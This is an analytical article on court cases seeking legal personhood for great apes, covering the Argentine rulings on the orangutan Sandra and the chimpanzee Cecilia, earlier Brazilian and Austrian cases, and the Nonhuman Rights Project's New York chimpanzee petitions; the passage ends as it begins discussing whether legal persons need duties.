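# Court cases seeking legal personhood for great apes: Sandra, Cecilia and the Nonhuman Rights Project's chimpanzees

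## What did the lawyers ask for, and where did the idea come from?

Since 2013, lawyers in Argentina and the United States have asked courts to free captive great apes by habeas corpus, which requires whoever holds a prisoner to justify the detention or let the prisoner go. The American lawyer Steven Wise's group, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), began in December 2013 with four chimpanzees in New York State: Tommy, Kiko, Hercules and Leo. Ten years later it took up the case of a group of chimpanzees in Michigan. AFADA, an Argentine association of officials and lawyers for animal rights, went to court in 2014 for Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, and later for Cecilia, a chimpanzee in the Mendoza zoo. Some Argentine judges recognised the apes as having rights, but no New York court has freed a chimpanzee.

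All these cases depend on whether an ape can be a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights, duties or both.

### Persons and things

Western law inherited from Rome a division between persons, who can hold rights, and things, which persons own. Animals were classed as things, and Wise, in *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* (2019), argued that this classification was so embedded in the law that nobody noticed it. The law can still protect a thing. Under an anti-cruelty statute, the state may punish a man for beating his dog, but the dog has no claim against him and usually nobody else can sue on its behalf. According to *One of us?* (2014), by the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), when Wise filed his suits American law treated animals as property without protected rights, and courts had applied habeas corpus only to human beings.

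The jurist John Salmond defined a legal person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties", so the term is not limited to human beings. New York judges later disagreed over whether that "or" should be an "and". A company is a person under this definition because the law lets it own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so someone with a claim against it doesn't have to sue each shareholder. Courts in India have treated a Hindu idol and the Sikh scripture as persons so that they could hold property, and New Zealand's parliament gave the Whanganui River a similar status.

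Legal persons don't all have the same rights. American companies, for example, have rights under the Fourteenth Amendment but no privilege against self-incrimination. Wise relied on the English scholar Peter Birks, who warned that calling something a person for one purpose creates a false impression that it has every other legal capacity. An ape's lawyer can therefore ask for one right without asking for others, such as the vote. But Birks's warning also weakens one of NhRP's arguments. Since 1996 New York has allowed people to set up trusts with pets and domestic animals as beneficiaries, and NhRP created such a trust for Kiko to argue that he was already a person. By Birks's reasoning, Kiko was at most a person for the purpose of benefiting from a trust, which left open whether he had a right to liberty.

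The leading New York authority is *Byrn*, a 1972 abortion case in which the state's highest court held that a fetus is human but not a legal person. The court called legal personality a matter of policy, not biology. NhRP's later brief for Hercules and Leo, the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus*, quoted this as proof that species cannot determine who is a legal person. That is a fair reading, but the brief omitted the part of the same sentence that said the policy question is, in most instances, for the legislature. NhRP was asking judges to decide that question.

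The brief also cited the many human beings who have lacked personhood, above all enslaved people. That history is more complicated, because the states that let owners sell enslaved people also tried enslaved people for crimes, and so treated them as having legal duties. Argentine lawyers use different terms for the same idea. They ask whether an ape is a *sujeto de derecho*, a subject of rights rather than an object of property, and they often call such an ape a "non-human person".

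### How a habeas corpus case runs

In New York, a petition opens the case, and under the New York State Senate's *§ 7002. Petition* either the detainee or "one acting on his behalf" may bring it. The procedure appeals to animal lawyers largely because a stranger can start it. In 1852 Louis Napoleon, a free black dock worker, obtained a writ in New York for eight slaves whom a Virginian woman was taking through the city to Texas, though he had no connection with any of them. The petitioner must also state the holder's pretext for the detention. In its *Verified Petition* (2013) for Kiko, NhRP stated the pretext as his holders, Carmen and Christie Presti, claiming him as property.

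A judge then reads the papers. *§ 7003. When the writ shall be issued* requires the court to issue the writ without delay or, if the petitioner does not want the detainee brought to the courthouse, an order to show cause. That order requires the holder to come and defend the detention, but it does not decide the case. NhRP asked for one for Kiko because there was nowhere suitable near the court to keep a chimpanzee. A judge who wrongly refuses the writ must pay the detainee a thousand dollars. But the judge must deny the petition if the papers themselves show that the detention is lawful. Tommy's and Kiko's cases never got past this stage.

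If a case goes on, *§ 7008. Return* (2014) requires the holder to swear a statement of "the authority and cause of the detention", which the petitioner may contest. Under *§ 7009. Hearing*, the judge then hears the evidence quickly and without much formality. The two outcomes in *§ 7010. Determination of proceeding* (2014) that matter here are the prisoner's immediate discharge and dismissal of the proceeding. Because the detention continues after a dismissal, a petitioner may try again, although a court can decline to hear the same grounds twice.

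Argentina also has habeas corpus, as well as the amparo, an action for the quick protection of constitutional rights other than physical liberty. Article 43 of the constitution provides for both. A claimant can bring an amparo against a public authority or a private party whose act or omission plainly violates a right, so long as no better judicial remedy exists. Habeas corpus protects physical liberty, and anybody may file for the detainee. It also covers an unlawful worsening of the conditions of detention. A lawyer can therefore challenge an animal's confinement through either action, and AFADA tried both for Sandra. In an amparo, the judge can order improvements without first deciding whether the animal counts as a detainee.

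### Why a sanctuary, and why detention

None of the lawyers wanted the apes released into a forest. An ape that has spent decades in a cage or a human household has not learned how to live in the wild, and the Americas have no wild population for it to join. In *Animal Rights in Brazil* (2010), the Brazilian prosecutor and law professor Heron Gordilho describes the case of two chimpanzees, Lili and Megh. A federal court had ordered them returned to nature, although the species has no habitat in Brazil. Gordilho believed the order would lead to their deaths, and the owner of their sanctuary sought habeas corpus to keep them.

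NhRP therefore asked for transfer to a member of the North American Primate Sanctuary Alliance. In its press release, *First-Ever Lawsuits Filed on Behalf of Captive Chimpanzees* (2013), it promised surroundings "as close to the wild as is possible in North America". At one member sanctuary, Save the Chimps, animals that had lived alone or in very small groups for decades now live in large groups, with hills, climbing structures and two full-time vets. Such a transfer is sensible animal care, but it is an awkward request in a habeas corpus case. Habeas corpus ends in discharge, and a chimpanzee in a sanctuary still lives behind a barrier under human control. The New York judges noticed this problem, and it hurt Kiko's case in particular.

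NhRP challenged detention itself because of the legal division between persons and things. A complaint about cruelty would have accepted that the owner could keep the animal if he treated it better. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, pointed out that the New York suits did not allege that the chimpanzees' treatment broke any existing law. NhRP wanted a ruling that caging them was unlawful even in good conditions, though its press release dwelt on Tommy's "dark shed" in a used trailer lot. AFADA never separated the two complaints so strictly. Its president, Pablo Buompadre, told the press that Cecilia lived in "deplorable conditions", alone and surrounded by concrete, and Argentine law gave him good reason to raise her conditions.

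### The Great Ape Project

The demand for liberty drew on philosophical work published twenty years before the lawsuits. In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer published *The Great Ape Project*, a collection of essays by primatologists, lawyers and ethicists. It opened with a declaration whose central demand, quoted in Discover's *On the Rights of an Ape*, was "the extension of the community of equals to include all great apes". The signatories used "community of equals" to mean those who accept that certain basic rights govern how they treat one another and can be enforced by law.

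They named three rights. The first is the right to life, with exceptions only in narrowly defined cases such as self-defence. The second is liberty. An ape detained without due process should be freed at once. People may detain an ape that has committed no crime only for its own good or to protect the public, and the ape can appeal to a tribunal through an advocate. The third is freedom from torture. Torture here means deliberately inflicting severe pain, even for someone else's benefit, which would include a good deal of medical research. The Great Ape Project's current *World Declaration on Great Apes Rights* distinguishes wild apes, who have a right to stay in the wild, from captive apes, who should have spacious quarters and the company of their own kind. The sanctuary petitions follow that distinction closely.

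Cavalieri and Singer argued from consistency. People already grant these three protections to every human being, including infants and adults with severe intellectual disabilities, who cannot claim a right or perform a duty and have guardians to speak for them. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have emotional and social lives, remember individuals for years and are aware of themselves, and in these respects they match or exceed some of those humans. Any test of mental capacity that includes those humans must also include the apes. Anyone who relies on species membership instead has to explain why that biological boundary should carry moral weight when the boundary of race does not. The Union of International Associations, which catalogues such campaigns, records the practical conclusion that human guardians should defend apes' interests in court.

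The British neuroscientist Colin Blakemore accepted that great apes need not be used in research at present, but he still held that the only secure place to draw the moral line is around the human species. Others thought Cavalieri and Singer had asked for too little. The legal philosopher Gary Francione objected to making rights depend on having a mind like ours, because he thought the capacity to feel should be enough.

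The Project first appealed to parliaments and the United Nations. In June 2008, a Spanish parliamentary committee voted to support it. Project Syndicate's *The Rights of Apes and Humans* (2008) called the vote historic, but a committee's declaration does not give apes any rights. By then, two groups of campaigners had tried the courts.

### Suiça and Hiasl

In 2005 Gordilho and others petitioned a criminal court in Salvador, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, for habeas corpus on behalf of Suiça, a chimpanzee in the city zoo. They complained that her cage was defective, cited the Great Ape Project and asked for her transfer to its sanctuary at Sorocaba. The judge, Edmundo Lúcio da Cruz, knew that the Supreme Court had held, in a case about a caged bird, that an animal can only be an object of law. He wrote in his judgment, published in English as the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Suica*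 (2005), that he could have rejected the petition but admitted it to provoke debate. He gave the zoo's authorities 72 hours to answer, then another 72, but Suiça died before they answered. On 28 September he dismissed the case without granting the writ, because it no longer had a purpose.

Gordilho argued that by admitting the petition, Judge da Cruz must have found that the chimpanzee had the capacity to bring it, and had therefore recognised her as a subject of rights. The judgment hardly supports that conclusion, because da Cruz dismissed the case without reaching its merits and explicitly left open whether habeas corpus can release an animal from a cage.

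The Austrian case did not use habeas corpus. Balluch and Theuer, who campaigned for Hiasl, tell his story in *Trial on personhood for chimpanzee Hiasl*. He was a baby when traders caught him in Sierra Leone and shipped him to Vienna in 1982 for a laboratory run by the company Immuno. Customs officers seized him because Austria had joined the treaty on trade in endangered species the day before he landed. Immuno sued for years to get him back, and it won. In 1988 a Vienna court held that animals, being things, have no interests of their own, so only the company's property rights counted. Activists and the animal shelter refused to hand him over.

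When the shelter ran into financial trouble, the campaigners feared that Hiasl would be sold abroad. In February 2007 they asked the district court at Mödling to appoint a legal guardian for him, which it could do only for a person. They argued first that the civil code of 1811 declares every human a person, and that chimpanzees belong in the genus *Homo* on the genetic evidence. This stretches the code's word "human" a long way. Alternatively, they argued that the code's drafters had followed Kant in tying personhood to reason, and that Hiasl could reason about what others wanted.

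The district court avoided both by finding that Hiasl was neither mentally disabled nor in imminent danger, the two conditions for a guardian. According to VGT, the campaigners' association, the provincial court then rejected the appeal because the campaigners had no standing to bring it. Austria's Supreme Court upheld the refusal, and the campaigners turned to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Catholic Exchange's *Quest to Have Chimps Declared Persons Rejected by Austrian Supreme Court* (2008).

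### Wise's strategy and AFADA's

Wise had advised on Hiasl's case, according to BioEd Online's *Chimp denied legal guardian*, but NhRP was never a branch of the Great Ape Project. Since 1985 he had been working towards a suit under the common law, which judges make and change through decided cases, and he deliberately avoided legislatures. Cavalieri and Singer confined their claim to the great apes, whereas Wise based his on autonomy, the ability to choose how to live and to act on that choice, and he meant to extend it later to elephants, dolphins and whales.

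The petition for Kiko included affidavits from nine scientists on chimpanzee behaviour and minds. They described animals that recognise themselves in mirrors, save tools for later tasks and put off a reward to get a better one. Mathias Osvath, one of the nine, said that chimpanzees have a sense of their own future and so can suffer from the prospect of endless confinement. From this evidence, NhRP argued on grounds of liberty that the common law already protects the choices of autonomous beings, and that Kiko is one. It also argued on grounds of equality that a court that protects humans with weaker abilities cannot refuse to protect Kiko merely because of his species. This second argument is a legal version of Cavalieri and Singer's.

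Some of the science was less firm than the rest. The passages on sign language and syntax took one side in a dispute that had run since the 1970s, when the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded that his signing chimpanzee was mostly imitating its teachers. Wise's argument did not depend on syntax, though, since a being can plan and choose without grammar. The petition's evidence was also about chimpanzees in general, so Kiko's own autonomy was an inference from it.

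He took the legal form from *Somerset v Stewart*, an English case of 1772. WIBX 950's *The Nonhuman Rights Project Filing Lawsuits for Legal Personhood Claims for Chimpanzees* (2013) reported that NhRP named the case as the basis of its suits. James Somerset, a slave whose owner had brought him to London, escaped, but the owner's men recaptured him and chained him aboard a ship. Third parties sought a writ of habeas corpus. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, issued it, heard the owner's claim that Somerset was his property, and set Somerset free, calling slavery "so odious" that only positive law, meaning law expressly laid down, could support it.

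Wise concluded from the Somerset case that a court can issue the writ before deciding whether the prisoner is a person, and that a judge can reject a claim of ownership without waiting for parliament. The parallel is imperfect, because nobody in Mansfield's courtroom doubted that Somerset was human. Mansfield had to decide whether English law let one man hold another, while a New York judge would have to decide that the law's protection of liberty extends beyond human beings.

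AFADA was much closer to the Great Ape Project and worked with its Spanish and Brazilian branches. The Independent described Pedro Pozas Terrados, who led the Spanish branch, as an AFADA director, and quoted him on "our sanctuary in Brazil", the one at Sorocaba where Suiça's lawyers had hoped to send her. In *Historic court ruling in Argentina orders zoo chimpanzee is moved to Sanctuary* (2016), the Brazilian branch, which calls itself the GAP Project, announced that it was ready to take Cecilia.

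## What did the Argentine courts decide about Sandra and Cecilia?

Only Cecilia obtained habeas corpus. Sandra's lawyers failed to get the writ, but in a separate amparo case they won a declaration that she was a subject of rights. An appeal chamber revoked the declaration in 2016 and kept only an order to house her properly. She reached a sanctuary three years later, while the courts were enforcing that order.

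### Sandra's habeas corpus petition

AFADA first asked the criminal courts to free Sandra, who had lived in the Buenos Aires zoo for about twenty years, and send her to Sorocaba. An investigating court rejected the petition in November 2014 (Fiorenza, *¿Pueden los animales ser reconocidos como sujetos de derecho?*, 2015), and two appeal judges upheld the rejection on 14 November. In the Cámara Nacional de Apelaciones en lo Criminal y Correccional's *Orangutana, Sandra Habeas Corpus* (2014), they reasoned in one sentence that an animal could not be a person because the Civil Code then in force defined a person as a being with the characteristic signs of humanity and the capacity to acquire rights and take on obligations. The code indeed had no place for an orangutan, but it also recognised companies, which show no signs of humanity, so this cannot have been its definition of every legal person.

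AFADA then appealed to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, the highest criminal court below the Supreme Court. Its ruling of 18 December 2014 consists of three short numbered paragraphs and an order. Judges Alejandro Slokar and Angela Ledesma wrote that on a "dynamic rather than a static interpretation of the law" animals are subjects of rights. They offered no argument for this and cited two books by Eugenio Zaffaroni, a criminal-law scholar and Supreme Court justice, one of which is a textbook he wrote with Slokar and a third author. In the last paragraph, they noted that a city prosecutor was already gathering evidence about Sandra's treatment. The third judge, Pedro David, agreed only with that paragraph. All three sent the case to the city's criminal courts, which had jurisdiction. They did not grant habeas corpus or order anyone to move Sandra.

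The judges split only over the paragraph on animal rights, and none of them wrote that Sandra was entitled to habeas corpus. But Reuters and *La Nación* reported that she could leave for a sanctuary because a court had found her unlawfully deprived of freedom. Mountain's *Argentine Appeals Court Rules Orangutan Has Right to Habeas Corpus* (2014), on NhRP's website, gave a similar account. It described a 2-to-1 decision and said NhRP would take it to the New York courts. In *Translation of Argentine Court Ruling* (2014), Mountain published the text and admitted that its meaning was unclear. The translation made it harder to follow by rendering *en el ámbito competencial correspondiente* as "by the corresponding jurisprudence". The Spanish calls for animals to be protected before whichever court has jurisdiction, which explains why the judges sent the file elsewhere.

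Many reports also wrongly said that the court had called animals "non-human persons". The two judges wrote of non-human "subjects" and never used the word "person". Lora (2018), in *De los sujetos no humanos hacia los animales no humanos*, objected that writers on the subject kept attributing to rulings things that were not in them, which she considered close to intellectual dishonesty.

### Judge Liberatori's amparo ruling

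In March 2015 AFADA and the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez filed a new case, an amparo, against the city government and the company that ran the zoo. Judge Elena Liberatori, whose court hears claims against the city, took evidence by Skype from three orangutan specialists abroad, despite the city's objection. They said that orangutans need privacy and space to move and climb, and that they suffer when they lose the ability to choose.

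The judge ruled on 21 October 2015 in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015), a judgment of the Poder Judicial de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires. She saw no legal obstacle to following the cassation court, and she went further than it had by calling Sandra a non-human person.

Liberatori's main argument came from Zaffaroni and starts from the animal cruelty law, Law 14.346 of 1954, which provides for fifteen days to a year in prison for anyone who mistreats animals or makes them "victims" of acts of cruelty. Criminal lawyers ask which interest each offence protects. Liberatori reasoned that the interest here cannot be somebody's property, so it must be the animal's own interest in not suffering cruelty. Zaffaroni calls that interest a right, and whoever has a right is a subject of rights.

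The argument is persuasive up to its last step, from legal protection to a right. Parliament made cruelty a crime at least partly for the animals' sake, and "victim" is an odd word for a damaged possession. But a cruelty law can protect an animal without giving it a claim, as the city argued. Liberatori's conclusion follows if a right is simply an interest protected by law, but not if a right must also give its holder some power to enforce it, at least through a representative, unless parliament created that power somewhere. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a right not to be treated cruelly, which would apply equally to cows and dogs and would not entitle an orangutan to leave a zoo that treats it well.

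Liberatori also insisted that her ruling left the Civil Code's two categories, persons and goods, unchanged. She compared "non-human person" to the "sentient beings" that France had just written into its code. The comparison works against her, because the French code still applies the rules on goods to animals, subject to the laws that protect them. Either Sandra had moved from one category to the other, or "non-human person" was a new name for a specially protected possession. The second reading fits much of the judgment. Liberatori relied on the code's rule against the abusive use of rights to limit the city's right of property. Her examples of animals that already have rights include benefits that employers could arrange for animals they own: the state pays the board and vet's bills of fourteen retired customs dogs, and a dog at a Santiago family court has fixed hours and holidays.

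In her order, she recognised Sandra as a subject of rights under the cruelty law and the rule against abuse of rights. She told two outside experts, the vet Miguel Rivolta and the animal-welfare specialist Héctor Ferrari, to write a report with the zoo's director, Gabriel Aguado, and made it binding on the city. She also required the city to guarantee Sandra suitable housing and activities that would preserve her mental abilities. She did not order a transfer, and wrote that the experts were to determine the best conditions for Sandra.

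### What the appeal chamber left standing

Both sides appealed. AFADA wanted the judge herself to order the move to Sorocaba or, failing that, the construction of new enclosures. The city argued that animals are things and that a judgment whose content depends on a future report is not a judgment.

Three appeal judges decided the case on 14 June 2016 in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016). They held that any inhabitant of the city could bring the case, because decent living conditions for an endangered ape in a public zoo are a collective good, and that nobody had shown a better remedy than the amparo. They declined to take sides on personhood, noting that legal scholars disagree and citing two critics of animal personhood, Edgardo Saux and Sebastián Picasso. It was enough for the judges that everyone agreed the law must protect Sandra from cruelty,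 as a being capable of feeling.

The chamber revoked the first two points of Liberatori's order, the declaration and the binding report, and confirmed only the third, according to its order, which Adre quotes in *El amparo en la justicia argentina* (2018). So the 2015 declaration has had no legal force since June 2016. The chamber did not need the declaration to protect Sandra, and revoked it without deciding that an orangutan cannot be a subject of rights.

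The chamber also refused to order the transfer. Rivolta and Ferrari had reported that Sandra, a cross between the Sumatran and Bornean species, found it hard to get on with other orangutans and was strongly attached to people. A move would put her through two traumas, the journey and the loss of her existing bonds, with no guarantee of a better life afterwards. The judges set minimum improvements to her enclosure and left the city free to move her later if it could ensure her welfare.

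Liberatori remained in charge of enforcing the order. In September 2016 her court gave AFADA's people free visits to check on Sandra and required monthly reports from the zoo, by then renamed the Ecoparque. The September order, *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016), uses the chamber's more modest term for Sandra, a "sentient being".

Villarino, who worked on Liberatori's team, describes in *Sandra* how the move eventually happened. Ferrari and the biologist Aldo Giudice recorded how Sandra spent her day and concluded that she could not behave as an orangutan should where she was. They then drew up standards for comparing the sanctuaries available in Brazil, Spain and Florida. In 2017 Liberatori rejected AFADA's choice, Sorocaba, and accepted the city's proposal, the Center for Great Apes in Florida. University vets examined Sandra under anaesthetic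 and found her fit to fly. She left Buenos Aires on 26 September 2019 and had to go through quarantine in the United States before she could join the sanctuary. The whole process was meant to find what was best for one particular animal, and the court would have had no reason to conduct it differently if nobody had ever called her a person.

Other courts have continued to cite the declaration since it was revoked. In 2021 an Argentine judge, Gustavo Castro, convicted a policeman who had shot a family's dog, Tita, and traced the recognition of animals as subjects of rights to the ruling on Sandra.

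### Cecilia as part of the community's heritage

Cecilia's case went before María Alejandra Mauricio, a criminal judge in Mendoza. AFADA said Cecilia's cement cage passed 40°C in summer and fell below freezing in winter, and that she had been alone there since her companions Charly and Xuxa died. On a surprise visit, the judge found her in the only corner that got any sun. The water trough was empty, and the cement walls had trees painted on them.

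The province first asked Mauricio to dismiss the case because habeas corpus protects only human beings. It then offered to send Cecilia to another zoo, Bubalcó. At a later hearing both sides agreed that the Brazilian sanctuary was the best option, and the judge gave officials six months to arrange the paperwork. By the time she ruled, on 3 November 2016, nobody opposed the transfer, so she did not need her lengthy argument about personhood to overrule anyone who wanted to keep Cecilia. The lawsuit still clearly mattered, since the province had resisted it at first.

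The ruling, available in English as the Tercer Juzgado de Garantías' *Presented by A.F.A.D.A about the Chimpanzee "Cecilia"* (2016), first explains why AFADA could sue. The constitution gives everyone a right to a healthy environment, which includes the natural and cultural heritage, and lets associations go to court to defend it. The wildlife law covers wild animals in captivity and makes protecting them everyone's duty. Mauricio concluded that Cecilia belonged to the natural heritage as a wild animal and to the cultural heritage through her bond with the people of Mendoza, and that her welfare was a collective good.

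This reasoning is in tension with Mauricio's later claim that Cecilia is not a thing. A community's heritage is something the community has, and Mauricio's precedents concerned sand dunes in a seaside resort and a group of statues in the town of Tandil. The two claims are compatible, because AFADA needed only some recognised interest to get into court, and that interest did not have to be Cecilia's. But habeas corpus does not require such an interest, so the heritage argument was unnecessary if Cecilia was a subject of rights. A judge could also have used the heritage argument, if it was sound, to improve Cecilia's life without deciding whether she was a thing or a subject of rights.

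Mauricio disagreed with AFADA on a point that seemed essential to its case. AFADA's president had argued that the detention was illegal because no competent authority had ordered it. Mauricio answered that a provincial law of 1897 had provided for the zoo, and that keeping Cecilia there had followed the law and the standards of the time. She added that societies change, as they had on women's votes and same-sex marriage. That may explain why people now object to zoos, but it does not explain which rule made a lawful detention unlawful. Her visit had given her plenty of evidence for a narrower ruling that Cecilia's conditions were unlawful, but she wrote instead that no cage of any size would be suitable.

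### From cruelty law to a person like a child of four

When Mauricio considered whether great apes are subjects of rights, the new Civil and Commercial Code still classed animals as movable things. She thought the law was incoherent because it called animals things but also punished cruelty to them, which presupposes that they feel it. This was Zaffaroni's argument, and she relied on it more heavily than Liberatori had. The law is less incoherent than she supposed. The legislature can forbid owners to torment their animals and still let them own animals, as it had just confirmed in the new code. Because the code is the main source of private law in Argentina, this is a serious objection to a judge reclassifying animals on her own authority.

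Her argument also shifts between animals in general and chimpanzees. Her points about cruelty law and sentience would apply to animals generally, and at one point she concludes that animals are subjects of rights. But her evidence was about chimpanzees. Two vets and a third expert had reported that chimpanzees reason, recognise themselves, grieve, deceive one another, make tools and pass on local cultures. Most of this is well supported. The list in the ruling also includes "moral status", which vets can't observe and which was part of what the judge had to decide.

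Mauricio cited the experts' finding that chimpanzees reach the intellectual level of a four-year-old child. She used it to fit apes into an existing legal distinction between the capacity to hold rights and the capacity to exercise them. She held that an ape, like a small child, has the first capacity but not the second, and that an organisation, a public body or any citizen could represent it. This is a good answer to the objection that an animal cannot have rights because it cannot go to court. It doesn't establish that apes have rights, because the law gives rights to newborn babies without testing their intelligence, though they can do far less than a chimpanzee.

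### Her replies to Borda and Saux

Mauricio responded to two Argentine critics by name. One was Guillermo Borda, who wrote a standard treatise on civil law. He held that the law recognizes persons who already exist rather than creating them. For him, a person is the man of flesh and bone who is born, suffers, dies, eats, plays, sleeps, thinks and loves, so the law cannot make persons of animals. Mauricio accepted his premise but replied that great apes are also flesh and bone, and also suffer, play, sleep and love. However, Borda had borrowed those words from the philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, who was describing human beings, not setting conditions for personhood. If they were conditions, most mammals would meet them, as Mauricio herself half conceded. Her agreement with Borda also separates her from Liberatori, who had argued that society constructs its legal categories and can change them.

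Saux had made two objections. Quoting Picasso, he asked whether turning animals into persons was a narcissistic illusion that forces them to be "involuntary actors in the theater of Human Law", when respect would mean leaving them in peace. Mauricio replied that animals are already involuntary actors, because people capture them, sell them and charge visitors to look at them. Her argument is stronger, because nobody was proposing to leave Cecilia in peace.

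Saux also objected that law governs conduct, while animals act from instinct, need or habit. Mauricio answered that some human beings have no will either and remain persons. That defeats any rule that each person must be able to act responsibly. Saux could still reply that the law gives personhood to human beings as a kind, whatever each individual's abilities. Mauricio's only answer was the genetic overlap between humans and great apes, which she put at 94 to 99 per cent in one place and 94 to 96 per cent in another. A court could not determine from either figure how much overlap is enough.

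Mauricio also cited the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights, under which every wild animal has a right to live free, as support from international law. Animal-protection groups drew up the declaration and proclaimed it at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 1978, but neither UNESCO nor the United Nations ever adopted it. Mauricio wrote mistakenly that UNESCO had issued it in 1977 and that the United Nations had approved it. The chamber in Sandra's case had made nearly the same mistake a few months earlier. The declaration binds no state, and without it the ruling has no international authority for a right to liberty.

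### The order and its wording

Mauricio finally held that habeas corpus was the right procedure because no provincial or national law provided a specific procedure for reviewing an animal's confinement. That is literally true, but her reasoning leaves out the amparo, which the Buenos Aires chamber had accepted for Sandra less than five months earlier. Adre recommends the amparo to animal lawyers because it can succeed even before a judge who rejects animal personhood.

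The order granted habeas corpus and directed Cecilia's transfer to Sorocaba before the autumn, "as agreed by the parties". It also declared her a "non human legal person" in the English translation, but the Spanish original, Tercer Juzgado de Garantías (2016), has *sujeto de derecho no humano*, a non-human subject of rights. The translation is defensible, because Mauricio equates the two terms in her reasoning and in one passage calls primates *personas*. But readers who know only the English will wrongly think that she used the word "person" in the order itself.

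Mauricio was vague about which rights Cecilia had and left the list to other state bodies, but she declared that animals have an inalienable right to be born free and to live in their own habitat. Cecilia was born in captivity, and Sorocaba is not a chimpanzee's natural habitat. If the right belongs to animals in general, the zoo's elephants, lions and bears had it too, but Mauricio only asked the provincial legislature to provide the legal means to end their confinement.

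In *Ser o no ser un simio con derechos* (2018), the anthropologist María Carman and the environmental lawyer María Valeria Berros observe that in Sandra's case one ape becomes a subject of rights while the rest of the animals remain "in the legal ocean of being things". Other Argentine lawyers would drop the choice between subject and object and create a third category, which would treat animals as specially protected objects to which people owe definite duties. That would remove the conflict with the code, but the animals would still have owners.

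Cecilia travelled to Sorocaba in April 2017. In its *Informe Completo Cecilia* (2017), the Great Ape Project's Spanish branch (PGS) called the judgment the first in the world to free a chimpanzee from a zoo.

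## Why did the New York courts refuse Tommy and Kiko, and how did Judge Fahey answer them?

The New York judges refused for three main reasons. They held that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties and so is not a person, that moving one to a sanctuary is not a release, and that NhRP was repeating petitions it had already lost. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, a judge on the state's highest court, rejected the first two reasons, but he accepted the third and voted with his colleagues not to hear the case.

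### The cages and the first petitions

According to NhRP's petitions, Patrick Lavery kept Tommy in a cage on his trailer lot in Gloversville, and the Prestis kept Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront in a crowded part of Niagara Falls. Stony Brook University had held Hercules and Leo, two young males, since 2010 for studies of how primates move. Jaffe (2015) recorded in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Stanley* that NhRP went to court in New York after learning that three of the state's seven known chimpanzees had recently died.

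In December 2013 NhRP filed three nearly identical petitions in the counties where the chimpanzees lived, and the trial judges refused all of them. The judges in Tommy's and Kiko's cases heard only NhRP's lawyers, and the judge in the third case heard from neither side, so the people holding the chimpanzees never had to answer the primatologists' affidavits. Fahey later called this evidence "unrebutted", which is accurate but means less than it would after a trial, because nobody had questioned the scientists or had to call other experts. The appeal judges didn't dispute the evidence either. They thought chimpanzees could be as intelligent as the affidavits described and still not be persons.

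### The rulings from 2014 to 2017

Appeals from New York's trial courts go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, chooses most of the cases it hears.

The Third Department decided Tommy's case on 4 December 2014. Peters (2014) wrote for all five judges in *People ex rel. The Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. She accepted that the lack of precedent did not settle the matter, because habeas corpus had always been flexible. But she held that rights come with duties, and that it was inappropriate to give chimpanzees a right to liberty because they cannot bear duties. She added that NhRP could ask the legislature for more protection. The legislature had already barred New Yorkers, with some exceptions, from keeping primates as pets.

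Four weeks later the Fourth Department dismissed Kiko's case, *Matter of The Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), without deciding whether he was a person. The judges held that habeas corpus is only for a prisoner entitled to immediate release, but NhRP wanted Kiko placed in "a different facility that petitioner deems more appropriate" (quoted in the New York Appellate Digest's *Because the Habeas Corpus Petition Sought the Transfer of Kiko, A Chimpanzee*, 2015). They also wrote that NhRP had not called his continued detention unlawful. But that was NhRP's whole case, and Peters had read Tommy's nearly identical petition that way. In September 2015 the Court of Appeals refused leave to appeal in both cases.

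The Second Department had dismissed the appeal for Hercules and Leo on procedural grounds, so NhRP filed a new petition for them in Manhattan. Judge Barbara Jaffe signed an order to show cause, which every judge had refused to do in 2013. The state attorney general's office had to defend the university at a hearing in May 2015. Jaffe ruled that NhRP needed no prior connection with the chimpanzees to act for them, and that the earlier refusal did not bar a new petition.

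She also wrote that the law's idea of a person had changed greatly since the days when husbands were thought to own their wives, but she was less sympathetic to NhRP's argument than this suggests. She thought the past treatment of slaves and women was no "appropriate analogy" for making animals persons, and noted that the law had not based rights on autonomy. The appeal court for Manhattan had not yet ruled on the subject, so the Third Department's decision bound her, and she dismissed the petition in July 2015.

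NhRP then brought second petitions for Tommy and Kiko to the same Manhattan court, with about sixty pages of new affidavits from Jane Goodall and five other experts on the duties chimpanzees perform among themselves and with people. Jaffe declined to sign either order, and on 8 June 2017 the First Department upheld her. Webber wrote for the court in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* that the petitions were repetitive and presented nothing new.

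A New York court may refuse a repeated petition if an earlier court has determined that the detention is legal, the petition raises no new ground, and justice does not require another look. In its published notes on Webber's opinion, NhRP objected that no court had ever determined whether the detentions were legal, and said that nobody could have known in 2013 that duties would matter. Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University who opposed the petitions, had already answered the second point in *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr*. He showed that NhRP's 2013 brief had claimed "some level of moral agency" for chimpanzees, on evidence that they make fair offers in economic games and shun those who break social norms. The first objection is better, because Peters had ruled that Tommy was not a person and therefore never examined his detention.

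Webber wrote that the court could decide the appeal "without even addressing the merits" because the petitions repeated earlier ones. She still addressed the merits, agreeing with the Third Department about duties and with the Fourth about transfers.

### Does a legal person need duties?

The duties argument has three premises. Habeas corpus protects only persons. A person is a being capable of both rights and duties. A chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties, because nobody can hold it legally accountable for what it does. If all three are true, habeas corpus does not protect chimpanzees.

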